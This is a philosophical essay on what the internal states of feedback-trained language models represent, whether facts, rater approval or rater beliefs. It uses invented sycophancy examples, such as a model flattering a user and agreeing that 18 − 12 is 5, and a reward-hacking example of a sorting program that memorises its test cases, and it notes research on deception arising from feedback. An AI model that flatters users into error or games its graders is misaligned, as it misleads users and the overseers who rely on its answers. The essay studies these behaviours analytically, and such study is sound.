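# Sycophancy and reward hacking as evidence of what feedback-trained models represent

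## How feedback training works and what makes a representation wrong

Large language models are programs that produce text, and developers train most of the widely used ones partly on people's judgements of their answers. Models trained this way sometimes agree with a user's mistake, or give wrong answers that the people judging them accept. Such answers raise the philosophical question of whether a state inside the model represents the facts incorrectly or correctly represents something else, such as what the judges will accept.

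*Sycophancy Is Not One Thing* (Vennemeyer, Duong and colleagues, 2025) illustrates sycophancy with an invented exchange. A user says they believe 18 − 12 is 5 and asks for the model's view. The model calls the user brilliant and agrees, yet it answers 6 when someone asks the same question without giving an opinion. The paper's main analysis uses only questions that a model answers correctly under a neutral prompt, so that ignorance is not mistaken for sycophancy. The failure is rare on questions this easy. Qwen3-30B-Instruct, one of the models in the experiments, agreed with almost none of the false claims until the researchers altered its internal activations. The example is still useful because nobody disputes the right answer.

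### Pretraining and feedback training

A model's training begins with ordinary text, which software splits into tokens (words or pieces of words). The model converts each token into a long list of numbers and uses these to compute a probability for every possible next token. The training algorithm then adjusts the model's parameters, the numbers that determine its behaviour, to make the actual next token more probable in that context and the alternatives less probable. It does this by reducing −log *p*, where *p* is the probability the model gave to the actual next token. This quantity is zero when *p* is 1 and grows without limit as *p* approaches 0. Developers call this stage pretraining, a name that Coelho Mollo and Millière describe as confusing in *The Vector Grounding Problem* (2023) because the stage is not preliminary.

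A model succeeds in pretraining by predicting text accurately, whether or not the text is true. If a web page contains the line "18 − 12 = 5", the model does better by predicting 5 than by predicting 6, the correct answer.

Developers usually follow pretraining with instruction tuning, in which the model learns to imitate written examples of instructions and good responses. Feedback training then adjusts the model so that outputs become more likely when human raters, or a program standing in for them, score them more highly. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, the best-known method, the model produces two answers to the same prompt, and a rater reads both and picks one. For the subtraction, one answer might correct the user and the other might agree. In the simplest version, developers record only the rater's choice, so the data do not show whether the rater knew the correct result,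 checked it, liked the tone or just preferred agreement.

Raters are too slow to judge every answer the model gives during training, so developers use the raters' choices to train a reward model, a second model that predicts which answers raters prefer. The reward model usually assigns each answer a score *r*, and the predicted probability that a rater prefers answer A to answer B is 1 / (1 + e^−(*r*_A − *r*_B)). Equal scores give 50%, and if the agreeing answer scores one point more than the correcting answer, the probability that a rater prefers it is about 73%. Training adjusts the scores until the predictions fit the choices raters made.

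The language model then writes answers to many prompts, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm changes the language model's parameters so that high-scoring answers become more probable. The objective also includes a penalty that grows as the language model's probabilities drift from their starting values, which keeps the text fluent. Each update makes many small changes to the parameters rather than inserting a rule such as "agree with users", and the internal states that helped to produce a high-scoring answer become more likely to do so again.

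Direct preference optimization reaches a similar result without a separate reward model. It trains the model directly on the pairs, raising the probability of answers raters preferred and lowering the probability of answers they rejected, again with a constraint on drift.

In both methods, the correct answer affects the feedback only through the rater's judgement. A rater who subtracts correctly and cares about accuracy will favour the 6. A rater who is in a hurry or dislikes seeing a user contradicted may favour the 5, and the algorithm treats both choices the same way. For code and mathematics, developers often replace people with an automated test, which also has gaps. Whatever assigns the score, whether a rater, a reward model or a test, is called the grader.

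### Sycophancy and reward hacking

Sycophancy is agreeing with or flattering a user at the expense of accuracy. Vennemeyer and colleagues distinguish the agreement from the flattery, and the opening exchange contains both. Let *c* be the user's claim, *y* the model's answer and *y\** the true answer. Sycophantic agreement occurs when *y* = *c* but *c* ≠ *y\**. In the opening exchange, *y* and *c* are 5 and *y\** is 6. If the user had claimed 6 and the model had repeated it, the agreement would have been genuine. Vennemeyer and colleagues count "You are brilliant" as sycophantic praise whether or not the user's claim is correct.

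Reward hacking is getting a high score without doing the task the score was meant to measure. Suppose a developer asks a model for a program that sorts lists, and grades the program by running it on ten lists. A program that stores the ten sorted lists and returns the matching one would pass every test without sorting anything. Sycophancy can be reward hacking if the developers wanted accurate answers but the grader rewarded agreeable ones. A model could also learn to agree from the conversations in its pretraining text, and that would not be reward hacking.

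"Sycophancy" and "reward hacking" both describe behaviour. We judge the answer "5" sycophantic by comparing it with the truth and with the user's claim, which doesn't show what the state that produced the answer represents.

### Content and the need for error

The content of a state is what it represents, and it determines when the state is correct. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Theories of Mental Content* (2004) gives the example of the belief that today is sunny. Whether this belief is true depends on both the weather and what the belief represents. On a cold, bright day, it is true, but the belief that today is hot is false.

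The subtraction "18 − 12 = 5" likewise has a public meaning, and on that meaning it is false whatever happens inside the model. The content of the model's internal state is a separate question. Reading that content off the sentence, because people interpret the sentence as arithmetic, would make the state's meaning depend on an interpreter. Not every state can get its meaning that way, because the interpreter's states would need meaning from somewhere too. *Teleosemantics*, a chapter in the collection *How Biology Shapes Philosophy*, argues that to avoid this regress, some states must have meaning without further mental states to interpret them, and that a theory of content has to explain how.

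Such a theory has to allow for misrepresentation, which occurs when a state is present but the condition it represents does not hold. An older version of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Theories of Mental Content* gives the example of someone who sees crumpled paper blowing down a street and takes it for a cat. The paper is the target, the thing the person's state is applied to, and *cat* is the content. The state is wrong because the content does not match the target.

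The simple theory that a state represents whatever causes it cannot account for this kind of mistake. Cats cause the cat-state, but on this occasion crumpled paper caused it too, so the theory implies that the state represents *cat or crumpled paper* and that the person has made no mistake. Any other cause would be added to the content in the same way. Philosophers call this the disjunction problem, after the "or" in the resulting content. In the language model's case, the state behind "5" would represent something like *the difference is 5, or a user has claimed that it is*, and the sycophantic answer would be correct simply because a user's claim had triggered it. Because the theory makes error impossible, it cannot distinguish representing a condition from merely reacting to things.

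### Functions from a history of selection

Many philosophers look to biology for the missing standard. Hearts pump blood and make a thumping noise at every beat, but only the pumping helped past animals survive and reproduce, so only the pumping explains why animals still have hearts. On the selected-effects theory of function, pumping is therefore the heart's function and the noise is a by-product. Karen Neander defined function in this sense precisely in 1991. On her definition, a part's function is to do what parts of its type did that contributed to the fitness of the organism's ancestors and so caused natural selection to favour the genes that produce such parts.

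A heart too damaged to pump still has the function of pumping, because that function comes from what earlier hearts did. A theory of content needs functions that persist in this way when the thing fails to perform them. A high rate of error also does not by itself count against a state's having the function of getting something right. Coelho Mollo and Millière give the example of predator detection, where one miss can be fatal, so a system may be worth having even if it raises many false alarms, each of which is still a misrepresentation.

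Functions can also change. A penguin's flippers descend from forelimbs that natural selection once favoured for flight, but they are no longer for flying, so some versions of the theory base function only on recent selection. Similarly, feedback training may keep a model's internal state for a different effect from the one for which pretraining first produced it.

Whether training counts as selection depends on how broadly one defines the word. Several defenders of the selected effects theory extend it to learning within a lifetime, and Justin Garson, a philosopher of biology, argues that a process can count as selection if it retains some items rather than others, even when nothing copies itself. Feedback training fits this definition fairly easily, since it strengthens some internal states over others because of the outputs they help produce. On the main rival view, a part's function is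 its contribution to some capacity of the whole system, regardless of the part's history, though defenders of selected effects reply that this does not adequately explain malfunction.

Teleosemantics is the family of theories on which a state's content depends on functions. Fred Dretske, an American philosopher, developed one of the early versions. He began with indication. A state *R* indicates a condition *C* when *C* holds and, under certain background conditions, the probability of *C* given *R* is 1. A state therefore cannot indicate a condition that does not hold. In 1986, Dretske proposed that a state represents *C* when it has the *function* of indicating *C*. A state can have this function and fail to perform it, which makes error possible. Coelho Mollo and Millière apply similar reasoning to language models, arguing that raters who reward accuracy give internal states the function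 of tracking facts.

### Dretske's magnetic bacteria

Dretske tested his own proposal on magnetic bacteria, and the result troubled him. These aquatic bacteria contain chains of tiny magnetic crystals, called magnetosomes, that line the cell up with the magnetic field like a compass needle. In the northern hemisphere, the earth's field dips as it runs north, so a bacterium that swims north along it goes down to the mud, away from the oxygen-rich surface water that would poison it. *South-Seeking Magnetic Bacteria* describes how researchers use this alignment to collect the bacteria. They put a bar magnet near a jar of mixed bacteria, and the magnetic ones swim to one of its poles and form a pellet of millions of cells.

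A bar magnet held above the water leads the bacteria up towards the surface, where they swim into oxygen and die. This looks like a clear case of what Dretske called "nature's way of making a mistake". The magnetosomes' function is to indicate where the oxygen-free sediment is, and the magnet makes them point away from it, so they misrepresent its location.

But we can equally say that the magnetosomes' function is to indicate the direction of magnetic north at the bacterium's location. They did that for its ancestors too, and that is how they led those ancestors to the mud. The bar magnet changes the local field, and the magnetosomes line up with the changed field. On this description, they have indicated exactly what they should. The bacterium dies because its surroundings have changed, and no state inside it is in error.

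The bacterium's death does not show which description is correct, because the magnet, the crystals, the bacterium's path and the oxygen are the same under both. An observer will see a mistake only if they have already decided that the organ represents oxygen-free sediment rather than magnetic north. Dretske concluded that, on his theory as it stood, the case was not an unambiguous example of error.

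*Magnetic Misfits* (2006), from the Woods Hole Oceanographic Institution, reports that in the southern hemisphere such bacteria swim towards geomagnetic south, which also takes them down because the field slopes the other way there. (It also reports an exception, a New England bacterium that does the opposite of its northern neighbours, and mentions a preferred oxygen level, so the "oxygen-free" of the philosophical example is a simplification.) A function stated in terms of oxygen covers both hemispheres, while a magnetic one has to be north for some populations and south for others. The oxygen description is therefore neater, but this is weak evidence about function. On the selected-effects theory, each population's organs get their function from that population's own past, and in the northern past, pointing north also meant leading to the mud.

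Philosophers call this the problem of distal content. The sediment is distal (far along the causal route), and the magnetic field at the cell is proximal (close at hand). The same problem arises in human vision. A person who looks across a room sees a chair, not a pattern of light on the retina, even though the chair affects the eye only through that light. A frog's prey detector raises a related puzzle.

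Dretske responded by requiring that a creature be able to keep learning new ways to detect the same distal condition. Adding a fixed second sensor would not be enough, because if the bacteria could also sense light, one could still say that their state represents *magnetic north or dim light*. If a creature can keep learning, there is no fixed list of proximal signals for its state to represent, and the distal condition is the only thing that all the routes share. The philosopher Barry Loewer objected that learning stops at death, which completes the list. Dretske's requirement also seems to deny definite content to innate perception. He later appears to have dropped it as a general condition on content, which left the question of what the bacteria's state represents largely unresolved.

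### From the fact to the update

The causal chain in feedback training is longer than the one between a magnet and some mud. It is closer to an example of Neander's, recounted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, in which a gene alters the shape of an antelope's haemoglobin. The animal takes up more oxygen, so it can move to higher ground, where the summer pasture is richer. It is then better fed, healthier and more likely to reproduce. Every effect from the oxygen uptake onward helped cause the gene's success, so none is a mere by-product, and the contrast between pumping and thumping doesn't help here.

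Consider what happens when feedback training strengthens the state behind a correct answer of 6. The difference between 18 and 12 is 6. The rater believes that it is 6, and therefore approves of the answer. The reward model, which has learned from many such approvals, gives the answer a high score, and the score leads to an update that makes the answer more likely next time. (An arithmetical fact does not cause a belief in the way that a fire causes smoke. The first link is easier to picture for factual questions such as which country a city lies in, which Vennemeyer and colleagues also used.) Each link suggests a different content for the state behind an assertion of some claim *p*:

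- *p* is the case. This is truth content.
- The rater believes that *p*. This is rater-belief content.
- The rater would approve of asserting *p*. This is approval content.
- The reward model would give the assertion of *p* a high score.
- An update would make the assertion of *p* more likely.

The candidates nearest the end of the chain, the score and the update, look the least natural, though they are not absurd. A reward model predicts what raters prefer, and when it predicts badly, an answer that no rater would endorse can earn a high score. Such an answer is a mistake if the state represents approval, but not if it represents the score. Direct preference optimization has no separate reward model, so the score is not a candidate there. If the state represents the update, then oddly, no output that training went on to strengthen could have been a mistake.

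The comparison with the bacteria is limited because the magnetic field acts on the magnetosomes before the bacterium moves, whereas a rater's approval comes after the model has answered. So the model cannot detect approval as a proximal signal of the facts. If a state in the model represents approval, it does so as a kind of forecast based on the prompt. Because nobody rates the conversation in ordinary use, that forecast has to be about what a rater *would* approve of.

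When the model agreed that 18 − 12 is 5, the state behind its answer was wrong under truth content, whatever raters would have preferred. Under approval content, the state was correct if raters would have picked the agreeable answer. If they would have done the subtraction and picked 6, it was wrong, because it predicted approval they would not have given. The two hypotheses therefore disagree about a false answer only when raters would have accepted it.

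They also differ when the answer is true. Suppose the model correctly answers 6, and a rater who has misread the sum rejects it. If the model's state represents the answer as true, the state is correct, but if it represents the answer as one the rater will approve, it is an error. Representing the answer as one the rater believes often gives the same result as representing approval, because people tend to approve of what they believe. But a rater may reject a true answer for its rudeness while believing it, or approve of a flattering one without believing it.

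| Output | Truth content | Approval content | Rater-belief content |
|---|---|---|---|
| True and approved | Correct | Correct | Correct if the rater believes it; an error if the rater approved only for some other reason, such as tone |
| True and rejected | Correct | Error | Error if the rater thinks it false; correct if the rater believes it but dislikes the answer |
| False and approved | Error | Correct | Correct if the rater shares the mistake; an error if the rater knows better and approves anyway |
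| False and rejected | Error | Error | Error if the rater does not believe it; correct if the rater shares the mistake but dislikes the answer |

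## The view that the states represent the facts

Truth content matches the ordinary verdict on sycophancy, which is that the model has made a mistake. The fullest argument for this view comes from Coelho Mollo and Millière, although they were answering a different question. They wanted to know whether a program that learns from nothing but text can have states about anything outside text, or whether readers supply all the meaning. Their answer takes two conditions from teleosemantics. A state must carry information about something in the world, and it must have a history of selection that gave it the function of carrying that information. Their "argument from post-training" is that training on people's preferences can supply this history. In steps, it runs roughly as follows:

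1. States inside a language model carry information about the world, which reaches them through text that people wrote.
2. Training on people's preferences strengthens the states that help to produce accurate answers, and does so because those states carry that information.
3. A state's function is whatever it did that explains why selection kept it.
4. So these states have the function of tracking the facts, and they misrepresent the world when they fail.

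### Information at second hand

Smoke carries information about fire because fires cause smoke. Fires don't act on a language model directly, but the people who wrote its training text had seen fires, and their writing reflects how fires behave. Coelho Mollo and Millière compare the model to someone who has never been near enriched uranium but can still think about it, because a chain of testimony connects them to people who have handled it. A language model's training text connects it to fires through the same kind of chain.

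As Williams (2025) points out in *Can structural correspondences ground real world representational content in Large Language Models?*, one difficulty is that people constantly use words for things that are nowhere near them. We talk about absent, past and fictional coconuts, so the word "coconut" is poor evidence that a coconut is present. Coelho Mollo and Millière rely instead on broad patterns in how people combine words, which do reflect how the world is organised. These patterns seem good enough for facts that writers often repeat, such as which country a city is in.

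Still, a state can easily carry information about something without representing it. The facts reach the model only through what people believed and wrote, so a state that carries information about the facts also carries information about people's beliefs, perhaps more reliably. Only the history of selection could favour the view that the state represents the facts rather than what raters believe.

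### Judges who rank by truth alone

Coelho Mollo and Millière illustrate the selection step with an idealised training run. It starts with a model that follows instructions reasonably well but has not yet been trained for accuracy. Judges compare its answers and rank them solely by which contains more truth and fewer falsehoods. Direct preference optimization then trains the model on their rankings.

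If judges compare a charming answer of 5 with a curt answer of 6 and pick the 6, the update strengthens the states that contributed to it. The same thing happens with questions about capital cities, boiling points and the dates of battles. The winning answers may share no vocabulary, length or tone, but they all fit the facts better than their rivals. The most obvious way for a model's states to help with so many subjects is to carry information about them. On the selected-effects theory, if training kept the states because they carry this information, then carrying it is their function.

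*Fine-tuning Language Models for Factuality* (2023) uses direct preference optimization to make models more accurate. It also cites earlier findings that a model that maximises a reward without restraint can exploit quirks of the reward function. Even training aimed only at accuracy has to measure accuracy somehow, and the model can learn the quirks of that measure.

Jumbly Grindrod, a philosopher of language, finds it odd that preference tuning, a "relatively marginal procedure", could make the difference between a model whose states are about something and one whose states are not, since pretraining is what makes these models impressive. Coelho Mollo and Millière reply that a system doesn't need to be impressive to have meaningful states, because quite simple organisms have them. They also accept a stranger consequence of their view. If a model went through pretraining only and by chance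 ended up with exactly the same parameters as a preference-tuned model, the two would compute the same things and give the same answers, but the states that owe their content to preference tuning in the tuned model would lack that content in the other. If so, a model's activations alone can't establish what its states represent, and experiments on its internals are relevant only when combined with an account of how training produced them.

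### Truth as a standard and accuracy as a task

Hofweber, Stengel-Eskin and colleagues (2024), in *Are Language Models Rational?*, reach a similar conclusion from a different starting point. They grant that a model's states represent the world and ask whether any of those states are beliefs. Truth is a standard of correctness for belief but not for imagining, so a person who falsely believes they are head chef at a French restaurant has made a mistake, while a person who only imagines it has not.

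Hofweber and colleagues argue that pretraining alone does not make truth a standard for a model's states. If a simple but false picture of the world helped a model predict its training text better than a true one, the false picture would be serving its purpose. Human feedback can reward truthfulness as well as prediction, and then truth can become part of what the states are supposed to achieve. They insist that truth has to matter by design, so training on text that someone chose for its truth might be enough, but training on text that happens to be true would not. Their argument gives truth content less support than it may appear to, because they assume that the states already represent claims about the world. They explain why a false state of this kind would be defective, but not why the state behind "5" represents a difference between two numbers rather than a rater's likely reaction.

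Williams asks what task a model is performing. In his example, Poland's capital moves from Warsaw to Kraków, but few people hear about it and a model keeps answering "Warsaw". The model has failed if its task is to name the capital, but succeeded if its task is to predict what people write. To decide which task it has, Williams uses the philosopher Nicholas Shea's rule that a system's task is to bring about the outcomes that stabilised its behaviour in the past. Frogs, for example, snap at small black flying things, but the habit lasted because those things were usually flies, so the task is to catch flies. Pretraining reinforces likely text whether or not it is true, but Williams argues that human feedback selects against inappropriate answers "in virtue of their semantic inappropriateness".

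Butlin and Viebahn (2025) draw a similar distinction in *AI assertion*. They hold that models fine-tuned for correctness may produce outputs whose function is to describe, and that models with only pretraining do not.

But a system's task does not settle what each of its states represents. Williams agrees and suggests altering a model's internal activations to see which correspondence its success depends on. He discusses an experiment in which Chen and colleagues pushed the activations for a city's name away from the pattern that matched its real coordinates, and the models became worse at naming the city's country. This is some evidence that the models were using geography. However, these models had received no human feedback, and the experiment did not test whether they were instead using patterns in how people write about cities.

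Goldstein and Levinstein (2024), in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, defend the assumption that training is the right sort of selection for teleosemantics. Evolution relies on random mutations, whereas a training algorithm adjusts parameters to lower the loss, which measures how badly the model is doing. They see no reason why this difference should matter, since both processes keep what works. But they concede that models learn first to predict text and "then to tell people what they want to hear", with no direct pressure to represent the truth.

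Defenders of this view answer that a model may represent the world because doing so helps it meet its training objective. A model that has to predict the words of a physics textbook would benefit from representing some physics. The same applies to feedback. If a rater can subtract and cares about the result, the model needs to get the subtraction right to win approval. So even a model trained entirely for approval would probably contain states that track facts. This is a good reason to expect such states somewhere in the model, but a weaker reason to think that the state that directly produces an assertion is one of them, because that state might combine the facts with a prediction of how the rater will react.

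### How a fact-tracking state could lead to a false answer

Even if feedback training has given some of a model's states the function of tracking facts, the model can still wrongly say that 18 − 12 is 5. Someone who holds that those states represent the facts can explain this in two ways.

The user's claim may have triggered the wrong state, much as crumpled paper can trigger a state that represents cats. The model would then wrongly represent the difference as 5. Coelho Mollo and Millière allow for errors like this, as long as training selected the state for the information it carries.

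Or the model may represent the difference correctly, as 6, and print 5 anyway. Williams describes how something similar might happen in pretrained models. When a model continues a text in the style of someone who is bad at geography, it might start from the correct capital and then move its answer away from it, because a wrong capital is a more likely continuation. Feedback training could produce a similar adjustment towards users' opinions. The sentence "18 − 12 is 5" would then be false even though the state that tracks the difference was correct.

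This second explanation keeps the fact-tracking state but somewhat weakens the case for truth content, which is a hypothesis about the state behind the assertion. The 5 came from a later state than the one that represents 6. If that later state was selected for choosing answers that please, approval content looks like a natural description of it. A defender could reply that the later state is more like a decision about what to say than a description of anything, just as a liar's choice of words doesn't express a second belief about the facts. Whether this reply works depends on how the model produces the answer.

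A further complication arises if raters preferred the agreeable answer during training, because training then strengthened the states behind that answer for producing it. No heart survived because it failed to pump, but here the apparent failure is part of the history that is supposed to determine the states' function.

### When raters reward more than truth

Real raters rarely resemble the judges in the idealised case. They often give a single preference based on helpfulness, tone and apparent accuracy together. Coelho Mollo and Millière argue that the three usual criteria for preference tuning (helpfulness, harmlessness and honesty) all involve the world. For instance, whether an answer helps depends on whether the user's task succeeds.

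This is plausible, but a state can involve the world without having truth content. If training kept a state because it led to helpful answers, the state might be correct whenever the answer helps. A rater's approval is also a fact about the world outside the text. So Coelho Mollo and Millière could be right that models' states are about something beyond language, even if those states have approval content.

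Raters who care about accuracy can still train a model to agree with users. Suppose, for illustration, that being correct adds one point to an answer's score and agreeing with the user's stated opinion adds two. If the user has stated no opinion, the correct answer, 6, leads by one point, and the formula for raters' choices gives it a 73% chance of being chosen. If the user has said 5, that answer leads by one point, and the chance of raters choosing 6 falls to 27%. The raters' preference changes even though they give accuracy the same weight in both cases.

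In a footnote, Coelho Mollo and Millière limit their conclusion to domains where preference tuning emphasised factual accuracy. I think this limit matters more for sycophancy than for the problem they were addressing, because whether a sycophantic answer is a misrepresentation can depend on what counts as a domain. If the domain is arithmetic, raters may have emphasised accuracy in it overall, and then the 5 is a failure. But sycophancy happens in a narrower class, arithmetic questions from users who have already given their own answer. Raters may have emphasised agreement there, and if that class is the domain, the argument gives no reason to call the 5 a misrepresentation. The footnote includes no rule for choosing between the two domains.

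How well the idealised case fits also depends heavily on what developers ask raters to do. In *Three Models of RLHF Annotation*, Coyne (2026) distinguishes raters who provide evidence about a fact from raters who provide evidence about what their community believes or prefers. Developers who ask "Given what you know, do you think that this model output is true?" are asking for evidence about a fact. If they just ask which answer a rater prefers, Coyne argues, they need not be asking for evidence about anything.

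Reynolds (2026), in *Grounding Without Corrective Control*, predicts that preference feedback will improve how well answers fit a conversation before it makes them more responsive to the facts. If this is right, ordinary preference tuning may preserve many states because of their conversational effects. Reynolds also distinguishes between a model having states with content and being able to detect and correct a new error. For example, a model may have states about Poland's real capital but no way to find out that the capital has moved.

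### Judges who go by what they believe

Even judges who rank answers only by truth have to rely on what they believe is true. Suppose Poland's capital moves to Kraków just before the judges start work, and none of them has heard. They will prefer "Warsaw" in good faith, and training will strengthen a false answer. Hofweber and colleagues themselves raise the objection that feedback may connect a model only to what the judges believe. They leave it open, but note that a similar puzzle arises for perception, which might seem to connect us only to how things appear.

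We can state the objection more exactly. Once a judge has given a verdict, the facts make no further difference to the update:

P(update | verdict, fact) = P(update | verdict)

Training can select for true answers, even though the algorithm registers only the judges' verdicts, because the truth of an answer can help to explain why judges approved of it. Natural selection has the same structure. Once we know how many surviving offspring an animal left, how well its heart pumped makes no further difference to how many copies of its genes it passed on. Hearts still have the function of pumping, because pumping helps to explain why the animals left offspring.

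The strongest reply for defenders of this view is that raters' beliefs usually track the facts, at least on questions they are competent to judge. One rater subtracts in their head, another uses a calculator and a third counts on their fingers, and they all arrive at 6. The fact that the difference is 6 explains why they agree, and why rewarding their judgements can make a model more accurate rather than just better at repeating their opinions. If we mention only the raters' beliefs, we leave out why those beliefs were useful to train on.

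How convincing this reply is depends on how reliable the raters are. Coyne mentions a style of reasoning, named after the eighteenth-century mathematician Condorcet, in which a majority of independent judges can be more reliable than any one of them. If three judges each have an 80% chance of being right about a yes-or-no question, their majority is right about 90% of the time. If each has only a 40% chance, the majority is right about 35% of the time, which is worse than a single judge. The judges must also be independent, and they aren't if they all read the same outdated atlas. The reply is therefore fairly convincing for simple subtraction and much less so for topics on which raters share a misconception.

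This view does not require raters to be right every time. If truth explains most of the approvals that shaped a state, the state's function could be to track the truth, and the occasional "Warsaw" that raters approved would still be an error. Cojocariu (2026), in *How Do We Ground 'Grounding'?*, objects that a model's selection history "borrows its world-connection from human raters". But people also depend on others for this connection, as the uranium example shows, and that alone does not stop their thoughts from being about uranium.

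A harder problem is that every answer strengthened by a rater's choice had the rater's approval, even when the rater was wrong, but only most of those answers were true. Dretske's appeal to many routes from one distant condition helps little here, because in feedback training every route from the facts to the update passes through the rater's verdict. So the reply shows that the facts help explain why training kept a state, but not that they should replace the rater's approval in that explanation.

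Coelho Mollo and Millière are not very troubled by problems of this kind, because they regard traditional worries about whether content is determinate as misguided once we treat theories of content as scientific explanations. This attitude is reasonable if the question is whether a model's states are about anything at all. It is harder to maintain for sycophancy, where whether an answer counts as an error depends on whether the state represents truth or approval. In a later post about their paper, they also allow that a model's contents may be partly "alien", tracking features of the world that matter for reward but don't match human concepts.

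## The view that the states represent raters' approval or beliefs

If training kept a state because raters liked the answers it helped produce, the state may represent what raters would approve of. If raters liked those answers because they already believed them, the state may represent what raters believe. In both cases, the facts would matter only because they usually match what raters approve of or believe.

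*Talking About Large Language Models* (2022) comes close to saying that the states represent approval. It suggests that a feedback-trained model completing the phrase "Boris Frump is a" is in effect answering a question about which words "that users and raters would most approve of" are likely to come next. But this describes the task of the whole model, which could perform it using internal states that represent many different things, including facts about Frump.

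*Do LLMs Really Represent the World?*, a paper for the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML), defends belief content more directly. It argues that language models have trouble meeting teleosemantics' requirement about a representation's selection history. It concludes that activations in a pretrained model represent co-occurrence statistics, meaning patterns in which words appear together, and that fine-tuning then redirects representation towards the beliefs people express in text and in their annotations of outputs. The paper also argues that a system can be competent about the world without representing it, at least as far as understanding is concerned. On this view, a model's skill at subtraction doesn't prove that its states are about numbers.

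The argument covers the beliefs of people who write fine-tuning text as well as those of raters. Also, an annotation records a choice, which may not reflect a belief about accuracy. A rater who picks the answer "5" because it sounds friendlier has not expressed an opinion on whether the subtraction is correct. The view that the states represent raters' beliefs therefore fits the argument's conclusion best when developers ask raters to judge accuracy.

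Other writers draw a different conclusion from models' dependence on people. *Do Large Language Models Advocate for Inferentialism?* (2024) holds that models have access to truths about the world only through the people who supply training data and feedback, and that these people can easily distort those truths. It takes this to support anti-representationalism, on which truth and reference belong to the practice of using language. Cojocariu points out that a frog goes hungry when its own detector misfires, whereas in feedback training the rater has the contact with the world and the model receives only a number. Cojocariu imagines settlers on Mars whose Earth-trained model keeps suggesting that they step outside for fresh air. The settlers' own language would soon adapt to their surroundings, but the model's would change only when someone trained it on new text. But someone who had learned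 about Mars from a bad book could give the same advice and would still be mistaken about Mars.

### Telling approval from belief

Lang and Forré (2025), in *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight*, separate what a person believes from what they value mathematically. They assume that a person judging an AI system's behaviour thinks in terms of features, such as whether a robot has grasped a ball. The person's score is then

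score = Σ (how strongly the person believes a feature is present × how much they value it),

where the sum runs over all the features. The score that developers would like to have uses the actual strength of each feature instead of the believed one. In one early experiment that Lang and Forré describe, people watching a video approved of a simulated robot hand that was only in front of the ball, because it looked to them like a grasp. They valued the right thing and had a false belief about whether it had happened. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (2024) proves that feedback from people who see only part of what a system did can lead to failures of this kind, including deception.

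The formula shows how two raters can make the same choice for different reasons. Suppose a user says that 18 − 12 is 5. The first rater knows that the answer is 6, but gives one point for correctness and two for agreement with the user, so "5" scores 0 × 1 + 1 × 2 = 2 and "6" scores 1 × 1 + 0 × 2 = 1. The second rater thinks that the answer is 5 and values only correctness, so "5" scores 1 and "6" scores 0. Both raters choose "5", and the training data are the same for both.

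If the state behind the 5 represents the rater's approval, it is correct in both cases. If it represents the rater's belief, it is correct only for the second rater, because the first knew that 5 was wrong. A developer could tell the two cases apart by asking the raters what 18 − 12 is.

It also matters who the rater is. *Talking About Large Language Models* mentions that preference data can come from paid raters or from a product's users. A paid rater may know that the user is wrong. If the user is the rater, the rater shares the user's mistake, so the state behind sycophantic agreement is correct whether it represents the rater's approval or the rater's beliefs. But a user may enjoy reading "You are brilliant" and reward it without believing it, and then the state behind the praise is correct only if it represents approval.

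### One thousand answers

Suppose a model gives 1,000 answers during training, 600 true and 400 false. Raters approve 90% of the true answers and 30% of the false ones, and training rewards exactly the answers they approve.

| | Approved and rewarded | Rejected | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| True | 540 | 60 | 600 |
| False | 120 | 280 | 400 |
| Total | 660 | 340 | 1,000 |

Training rewarded approved answers whether they were true or false, so in statistical terms approval *screens off* truth from reward. Someone who favours approval content can add that approval fits the history without exception, since raters approved all 660 rewarded answers and none of the 340 unrewarded ones. Truth has 180 exceptions, because training rewarded 120 false answers and did not reward 60 true ones.

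Someone who favours truth content will say that truth helps explain the raters' approval, since they were three times as likely to approve a true answer as a false one. At these rates, a model that gave only true answers would have earned 900 rewards, and one that gave only false answers would have earned 300. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains that selection favours a trait *for* some property only if the property causally contributed to the selection. The truth of the answers did contribute, though only through its effect on the raters.

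The screening-off argument is also risky for the approval view, because it applies beyond approval. When developers use a reward model, the score screens off the rater's approval from the update, just as approval screens off truth. If the states always represented the later cause instead of the earlier one, they would represent the score rather than approval, and the update rather than the score. Defenders of the approval view need some other reason to stop at approval.

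The absence of exceptions is a somewhat better argument, but a state can have a function that it sometimes fails to perform, as when a predator detector gives a false alarm. The numbers do show that truth content depends on the raters in a way that approval content does not. If the raters had approved 60% of the true answers and 60% of the false ones, truth would explain none of the rewards and this history would not support truth content, but approval would explain the rewards as well as before.

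Raters' beliefs fall between truth and approval in how closely they match reward. Suppose the raters believed 90 of the 120 false answers they approved and knew the other 30 were wrong. Suppose they also disbelieved 40 of the 60 true answers they rejected, and believed the other 20 but disliked their tone. If they judged all the remaining answers correctly, belief and approval differed on only 50 answers, compared with 180 for truth and approval. Approval therefore screens off belief from reward too, so anyone who prefers approval to truth on these grounds should, to be consistent, also prefer approval to belief.

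### Food for the frog

A better reason for stopping at approval comes from the work of Ruth Millikan, a founder of teleosemantics. Dretske asked what a state has the function of indicating, while Millikan asks what the state's users needed to do their own job. These users, which she calls *consumers*, may be other creatures or other parts of the same creature.

Her best-known case is the frog, which darts out its tongue at anything small, dark and moving. The consumer of the frog's visual state is its prey-catching system. This system exists today because it fed the frog's ancestors, which it did only when there was food where they snapped. Millikan concludes that the state represents the presence of frog food, even though anything small, dark and moving triggers it. A frog that snaps at a pellet has therefore made a mistake.

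Feedback training has a similar structure. A state in the model leads to an answer, as the frog's visual state leads to a snap, and the answer gets a reward only if the rater approves. Of the 1,000 answers, 60 true ones got no reward and 120 false ones got the full reward. On this comparison, approval is like food, and truth is more like being small, dark and moving, because it usually predicts reward.

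This also helps explain why the content should not be the training update. Millikan's theory identifies content with the condition that the response needed in order to bring a benefit, not with the benefit itself. The frog's state represents food, even though the prey-catching system persisted because eating led to survival. By the same reasoning, the model's state represents approval, and the strengthening of the state corresponds to survival. This reasoning applies most clearly to direct preference optimization. With a reward model, the condition that the response needed seems to be a high score rather than approval.

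Several objections to Millikan's account of the frog also apply to the model. A frog needs gravity and oxygen to catch a fly, but nobody wants to include them in what it represents. Millikan answers that content covers only conditions that vary with the state. This also excludes the electricity supply to the developers' computers from what the model represents. A harder objection is that snapping at a fly does not benefit the frog if the fly carries a disease or a crow is standing nearby, so the content might have to be *food that is not infected, with no crow about*. For the model, it might become *approval by a rater whose choices the developers did not later throw out as careless*.

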